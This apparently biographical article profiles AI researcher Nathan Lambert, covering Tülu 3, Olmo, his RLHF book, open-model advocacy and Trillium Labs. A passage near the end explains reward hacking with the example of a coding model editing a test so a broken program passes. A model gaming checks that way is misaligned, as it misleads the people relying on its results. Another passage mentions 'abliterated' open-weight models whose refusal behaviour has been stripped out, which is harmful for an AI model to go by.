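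Two months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which is trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. In one experiment, DeepSeek applied RL with programmed checks to a base model without fine-tuning it first. The model's success rate on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. After that, many researchers wanted to train models this way, and RLVR became a common name for the method.

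DeepSeek had not taken the method from Ai2. It used GRPO, an RL algorithm it had published nine months before Tülu 3, and which Lambert and his colleagues mention as something to try later. The Tülu 3 team had also limited answers in this stage to 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, which left little room for the long reasoning that made R1 effective. The team had a version of the right method and a good name for it, but had not seen how effective it could be.

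Lambert wrote of 2025 that "we were too slow to react to reasoning models", given that the team "had been doing similar stuff with Tülu 3". Ai2 released its own family of reasoning models ten months after R1.

### Olmo 2 and Olmo 3

Tülu 3 was built on Llama, whose training data Meta had never released, so nobody could tell whether a skill came from Ai2's recipe or from Llama's earlier training. With Olmo, Ai2 could publish both the base model's training data and the post-training recipe. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes base models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, which the team post-trained with the methods of Tülu 3, including RLVR, on data with permissive licences. The resulting Instruct models were competitive with open-weight models of similar size, and with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. The release included thousands of intermediate versions, so researchers could see how a model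 changed during training.

Lambert had wanted to release Olmo 3 in June or July 2025, but the release slipped to November after the team got a chance to train a larger model. *Olmo 3* (2025) covers models of 7 and 32 billion parameters in several versions. Base is the foundation for the others, Think writes out its reasoning before answering, and Instruct gives shorter, direct answers. Think and Instruct went through the same three training stages as Tülu 3: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RL.

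RL-Zero, a 7B version meant mainly for research, skips the first two stages and applies RL directly to the base model. When RL improves a model whose original data are secret, it is unclear whether the model learned something new or the training brought out solutions it had already memorised. With Olmo 3, researchers can search the data to find out.

The 32B Think model was the strongest fully open reasoning model at its release. On reasoning tests the team chose, it came close to Qwen 3 32B, one of the best open-weight models of its size, after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, drew attention instead to the openness of the release.

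### Credit in a large team

These releases are good evidence of what Ai2's recipes could do, but much weaker evidence of what any one person contributed. Olmo 3 Think's scores depend on the base model and its data as well as on post-training, and dozens of people worked on each release. The Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 papers both include a note calling the work "a team effort".

The Tülu 3 paper lists seven core contributors: Lambert (the first author), Jacob Morrison, Valentina Pyatkin, Shengyi Huang, Ivison, Faeze Brahman and Lester James Miranda. Its citations give some clues about what several of them brought to the project. The RL stage, for instance, follows implementation details that Huang had published, and the training data on when to decline a request builds on a project led by Brahman. Ivison had led both Tülu 2 and an earlier comparison of DPO with PPO. Pyatkin also worked on both versions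 of RewardBench.

Lambert's most distinctive contribution seems to have been getting the project started and keeping it together. He says that he sent 40 per cent more Slack messages than anyone else at Ai2 during the post-training of Tülu 3 and Olmo 2, and that he received an award called "The Cat Herder". His account is consistent with his position as first author on the Tülu 3 paper, but it doesn't show which technical decisions were his.

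Some descriptions go further and say he co-led Olmo. In *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*, GeekWire gives the title of co-lead to Hannaneh Hajishirzi, a University of Washington professor who is also an author of RewardBench 2. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, uses the narrower phrase "post-training lead building Olmo models" in *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience*. "Co-led" is reasonable if it means he led one of the main stages of the work, but misleading if it suggests he directed the training of the base models.

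Awards can also make it hard to separate Lambert's own contribution from his team's. Manning, the publisher of his book on RLHF, says he has won the Best Theme Paper Award at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. The first OLMo paper won that award in 2024, and it is one of the papers he says he squeaked onto. When he left Ai2, he wrote, "With how media works, I often think I get more recognition than I deserve." He thinks the idea that people know about Ai2 because of his writing is partly true but exaggerated.

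### Leaving Ai2

His last day at the institute was almost certainly 1 June 2026. The *Interconnects* listing on Play Podcasts gives 2 June as the date of the audio version of his farewell post, and the post includes a note he had sent to colleagues "yesterday", on his last day.

By then much of the Olmo team had gone. On 12 March Ai2 announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was stepping down. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that "the cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary" and that the board had to consider whether a nonprofit should spend its donors' money trying to keep up. Later that month Farhadi, Hajishirzi and two other senior figures moved to Microsoft. By May, GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 staff at Microsoft, a group it said included the core of the Olmo effort. Among them were Dirk Groeneveld, Kyle Lo and Luca Soldaini, whose conversation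 with Lambert in Hawaii had led Lambert to Ai2.

Funding was part of the reason for the departures, according to people who spoke to GeekWire anonymously. Ai2's main funder, a foundation created under the instructions of Ai2's late founder, Paul Allen, was replacing general annual funding with grants for specific proposals. GeekWire's sources expected the foundation to favour practical applications over building open models. The foundation replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that its own plans were still taking shape. Ai2 called the losses "a small number of departures" and said it remained committed to fully open AI. Its programmes for 2026 were already fully funded.

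Lambert doesn't mention the funder in his farewell. He writes that after Olmo 3 "it was clear that some changes were coming" and that he never managed to start another large post-training project. He wanted "a new start and fresh perspectives", and nearly took a job in industry. His main professional reason was that fully open post-training recipes were about as far behind the leading laboratories as they had ever been, and falling further behind. He wanted to fix that but wasn't yet sure he could do it that year.

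## Writing, advisory work and Trillium Labs

While at Ai2, Lambert also wrote Interconnects, worked on a textbook about RLHF and campaigned for American open models. He did much of the campaigning in "weekend cram sessions", as he called them in his farewell on Interconnects. By the time he left Ai2, he had a large audience and a set of aims that he carried over to Trillium Labs.

Interconnects carries explanations of research, reactions to new models, interviews and arguments about policy. Its Substack address still begins with the word "robotic", so it probably dates from his years in robot learning. Simon & Schuster's author biography says people view its articles "millions of times annually", a figure that doesn't separate regular readers from occasional ones. The podcast edition had reached 171 episodes by early December 2026. Lambert also appears on other people's programmes. In the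 Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*, he describes how DeepSeek's success led a wave of Chinese companies to release strong open-weight models, until DeepSeek was losing its lead among them.

His main collaborator on the newsletter is Florian Brand, a model evaluation specialist at Prime Intellect, which sells tools for training open models. Brand helps him keep track of new open models, and the two now record a monthly podcast, as Lambert notes in *Podcast #21* (2026).

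### The RLHF book

Lambert began serious work on the book on 20 May 2024. He wanted to write the book he had needed when he started in post-training, and he made the chapters free to read online. Interconnects' *What I've been building*, from spring 2026, reports that the text had just gone into production at Manning, with printing due about two months later. He describes the book as a route from beginner to expert, and not necessarily an entry-level text. A free series of video lectures accompanies it.

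The first two lectures give an overview of post-training, then cover instruction fine-tuning, reward models and rejection sampling. In rejection sampling, a language model generates several answers to each prompt and is then trained on the ones a reward model rates best. The third lecture covers policy gradients, the family of RL algorithms that includes PPO and GRPO. These algorithms make answers more likely if they earn more reward than expected and less likely if they earn less.

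Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem four times and earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. A simple version of the method uses the average, 0.5, as the expected reward, so the two correct answers get a weight of +0.5 and the two wrong ones get −0.5. If all four attempts had been correct, every weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. Developers therefore look for problems that a model solves only some of the time.

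A printed book on this subject will date quickly. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell on 20 November, Lambert (2026) said that recipes had changed more in the past year than in the previous three. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, had introduced a recipe in which developers train a specialist model for each subject, then use these models to teach a single student model. The student generates its own answers and learns from the specialists' evaluations of them. DeepSeek and Nvidia soon adopted the approach, and the web version of the book already covers it.

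### The case for American open models

In August 2025 Lambert launched the ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models, with a memo calling for investment in open models in the United States. He has since described the memo as "arguably a manifesto". He argues that research settles where ideas are accessible and spread quickly, and he thinks China is on course to become the home of AI research within a few years because American laboratories have become so closed. He also points out that American companies that want to run and adapt their own models have often had to choose Chinese ones.

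The ATOM Report, which he and Brand published in 2026, measures model adoption. Raw download counts are misleading because small models, which run on ordinary computers, get far more downloads than large ones, and older models have had longer to accumulate them. The report's Relative Adoption Metric corrects for both size and age. A score above 1 means that a model is on track to become one of the ten most downloaded models of its size ever.

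In a hypothetical case, a large model needs 200,000 downloads by day 30 to be on track, and a small one needs 2 million. If the score were a simple ratio of actual to required downloads, a large model with 300,000 would score 1.5 and a small one with 1 million would score 0.5.

The report traces the rise of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and the growing influence of Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, three Chinese developers outside the largest companies. Lambert and Brand also found in their data that early adoption of Google's Gemma 4 was very high. But downloads are a poor measure of use, because a company may download a model once and then serve it to millions of people. Lambert conceded in November 2026 that the most valuable uses of open models run on private infrastructure, where outsiders can't count them.

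He and Brand also track how far open models trail closed ones. They take an open model's score on a general index, find the leading closed model it has just overtaken, and count the months since the closed model came out. On the December podcast, Lambert put the usual gap at eight to nine months for American open-weight models and four to six for Chinese ones. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was about six months behind, making it the first American model in some time to come close to the Chinese range.

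These figures depend heavily on the index. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, the gap between open and closed models widened, partly because open models did badly on the new science tests. Lambert thought the old version had made open models look better than they were.

Investment is less certain to close the gap than the ATOM memo suggests. In *Open-source AI without Jensen*, a post from 14 November, Lambert quotes Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, on why nobody had spent a few billion dollars to beat the Chinese models: "It's not money, it's talent." Lambert agrees completely, and adds that even an organisation with billions of dollars and solid staff may fall short. He wrote the post after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, a departure he expected to end a major source of funding for open models. Nvidia reinstated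 Huang nine days later, NPR reported. The following week, a company that had closed its advanced AI laboratory in July released Ergo. By then Lambert was "cautiously very optimistic".

### Why he favours openness

Lambert says his work has three aims: to explain how the most advanced models are changing, to help create a varied ecosystem of open models, and to build institutions whose people will carry on both. The second aim comes from his worry about concentration of power, which he says has motivated him for three or four years. If a few companies control the strongest AI, they also control who may study it and who benefits from it.

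In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Lambert sorted supporters of open models into four groups, according to whether they care most about business strategy, scientific progress, concentration of power or freedom. He placed himself in the scientific progress group, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. He also gave the students a more personal reason for his support: building open models set him apart when he was not an AI insider. He freely admits that arguing publicly for openness has helped his career.

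In his *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026), Lambert points readers to his own argument that open models will complement closed ones rather than replace them, and that companies will adapt open models to particular jobs. A medium-sized model trained for one task can be much cheaper to run than a general model from OpenAI or Anthropic. These savings have been slow to arrive because a chip shortage lets the companies that serve open models charge high margins too.

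### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer can patch a closed model, block a user or switch the model off, but can do none of these things to downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, adds that future users may find it trivial to get round the safeguards of a 2026 model, while some of the information it contains, particularly about biology, will be as dangerous as ever. People can already remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and by October 2026 at least two services offered "abliterated" versions, which have had the tendency to refuse requests removed.

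In the Harvard lecture, given for a course on AI safety, Lambert asked whether open technology platforms are controllable. Eight days later he set out much of his answer in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* In the post he defended his earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released the weights of its model Claude Mythos. Mythos, announced in April 2026, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and several commentators had predicted disaster if criminals got hold of it.

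His evidence was GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. He judged it about as capable at hacking as Mythos, and more than a month after its release he saw little public sign of catastrophe. He thinks defenders will adopt such models faster than attackers, who usually have less money. An attack also takes several steps. The research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from any Firefox user who opened it, but a criminal would still have needed to get people to visit the page.

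He admitted he was nervous about this conclusion, because October had brought a rush of serious software vulnerabilities and he is not a security expert. He came to doubt that "fine" was the right word for the expensive repairs ahead. His doubts are justified, since a month or so is a short trial and the absence of visible disasters is poor evidence against secret theft, which Lambert thinks hostile actors have probably already carried out with such models. He had conceded in April, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, that the danger to computer systems was harder to dismiss than earlier, more hypothetical warnings about biology.

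More importantly, even if GLM-5.3 is safe, some later model may turn out to be far more dangerous, and by then nobody could take it back. Lambert comes closer to answering this objection in his November post, where he argues that shutting down open models would also be hard to undo. He says a shutdown would concentrate power, reduce safety research and slow long-term innovation, and that lifting the restrictions later would not quickly restore what had been lost.

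This is a serious drawback, but a government can repeal a ban, even if the researchers and companies it drove away are slow to return. No government can delete every copy of a released model. Lambert's position is therefore strongest if the next few generations of open models can do only moderate harm. He does expect some harm, and in the same post he calls a major hack driven by a popular Chinese open-weight model "a matter of when, not if".

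Lambert suggested that the biggest short-term risk could come from AI companies failing to secure their own systems. A reader replied in the comments on Interconnects that this counted against powerful open weights, because anyone could run them without securing anything. Lambert's argument about concentration of power doesn't resolve this problem.

### Self-improving AI

Lambert has been more sceptical than many people at the leading laboratories about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. He accepts that AI poses real risks, but wants to see evidence that runaway progress is close. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, a September 2026 discussion with Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI, Lambert (2026) asks whether laboratory staff are growing more alarmed because of measurements that outsiders haven't seen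 or because the culture around them has changed.

Denain's most striking evidence was that OpenAI researchers' spending on Codex, the company's coding agent, had been doubling every month, a rate that would increase it 64-fold in six months. But spending measures how much AI the researchers use rather than how capable it is, and some of the rise may have come from researchers switching from ChatGPT, which the figures left out. Denain did not consider the trend strong evidence of an explosion in AI capabilities within six months, but he thought the general case was good enough to take the possibility seriously. Both men stressed their uncertainty. Lambert returned to the subject on the December podcast with predictions for 2027.

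### Advising companies in the field

In 2026 Lambert also advised Arcee AI and Mercor. Arcee is an American startup that trains open-weight models called Trinity, the largest of which has about 400 billion parameters. Mercor recruits experts to produce training data and tests for AI developers. Both companies have a commercial interest in questions that Lambert writes about.

A campaign for investment in American open-weight models could benefit Arcee directly. Interconnects' *arcee ai goes all in on open models*, a long interview with the company, includes a section on its manifesto for American open weights. Mercor's interest is less obvious, but the December podcast included a debate on whether American data companies should sell to China. Brand has a similar interest through Prime Intellect, which Lambert mentioned on air just before saying that the economy around open post-training was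 "taking off".

His commentary reads as more than promotion. He has said that the best open models are somewhat tuned to public tests, and that Nvidia's Nemotron models had not yet met Nvidia's ambitions for them. He was unenthusiastic about Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, despite its excellent benchmark scores, and thought its training might have been slightly overdone. Still, readers should know about his advisory roles when he writes about American open models or the market for training data. His technical claims are easier to check independently than his forecasts of how large those markets will become.

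### Trillium Labs

Trillium Labs is Lambert's attempt to improve open post-training recipes, whose state had troubled him when he left Ai2. The news aggregator Digg reported that Trillium was announced on 2 October 2026, with Tom Zick, his co-author on Reward Reports, as co-founder. Digg also reported initial backing from Halcyon Futures, which supports new AI safety organisations, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Digg is a second-hand source, so the funding is less certain than Lambert's role.

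The reported plan is to produce open recipes, along with infrastructure to study multi-agent systems and reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score without doing the task. For example, a coding model asked to fix a program might change the test so that the broken program passes. Reward hacking is closely related to the objective mismatch Lambert studied at Berkeley.

Lambert (2026), in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, lists six questions that he thinks researchers have badly neglected:

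- how to design the software around a model, which controls what information it sees and when
- how training gives a model its personality, and how that affects safety and trust
- how to build open collections of tasks for RL
- how to control the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers
- how to predict the results of a large RL run from smaller ones
- how the performance of groups of models changes as the groups grow

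The fifth matters especially to a small laboratory, which can afford very few large runs. Cost is the most obvious threat to the plan. At Cornell, Lambert warned that complete, state-of-the-art post-training was moving out of reach for most researchers, as pretraining had by early 2023. He showed SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training and RL grew from 5 to 55 per cent of the computing power used by Anthropic and OpenAI between early 2024 and late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67 to 7 per cent.

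Some of the increase comes from longer tasks. In one of Microsoft's training runs, a typical attempt at a mathematics or science problem took 7 minutes, while one at a software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns. Lambert thinks the problem can be solved with enough funding and commitment. Ai2's board had just questioned whether a nonprofit should try to keep up with such costs, although developing training recipes for medium-sized models is a narrower goal than building models from scratch.

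Lambert seems to have begun preparing Trillium Labs before he left Ai2, since the lab had a Hugging Face page by about May 2026, with one member and no public models. In early December he was still waiting for furniture for his new office, and there was no sign of a model, data set or recipe under the lab's name. The research papers he lists for June to September 2026 came out before the announcement, so they are not evidence of what Trillium can do. Two months is very little time for this kind of work. Tülu 3 took a much larger team from the summer to November 2024.
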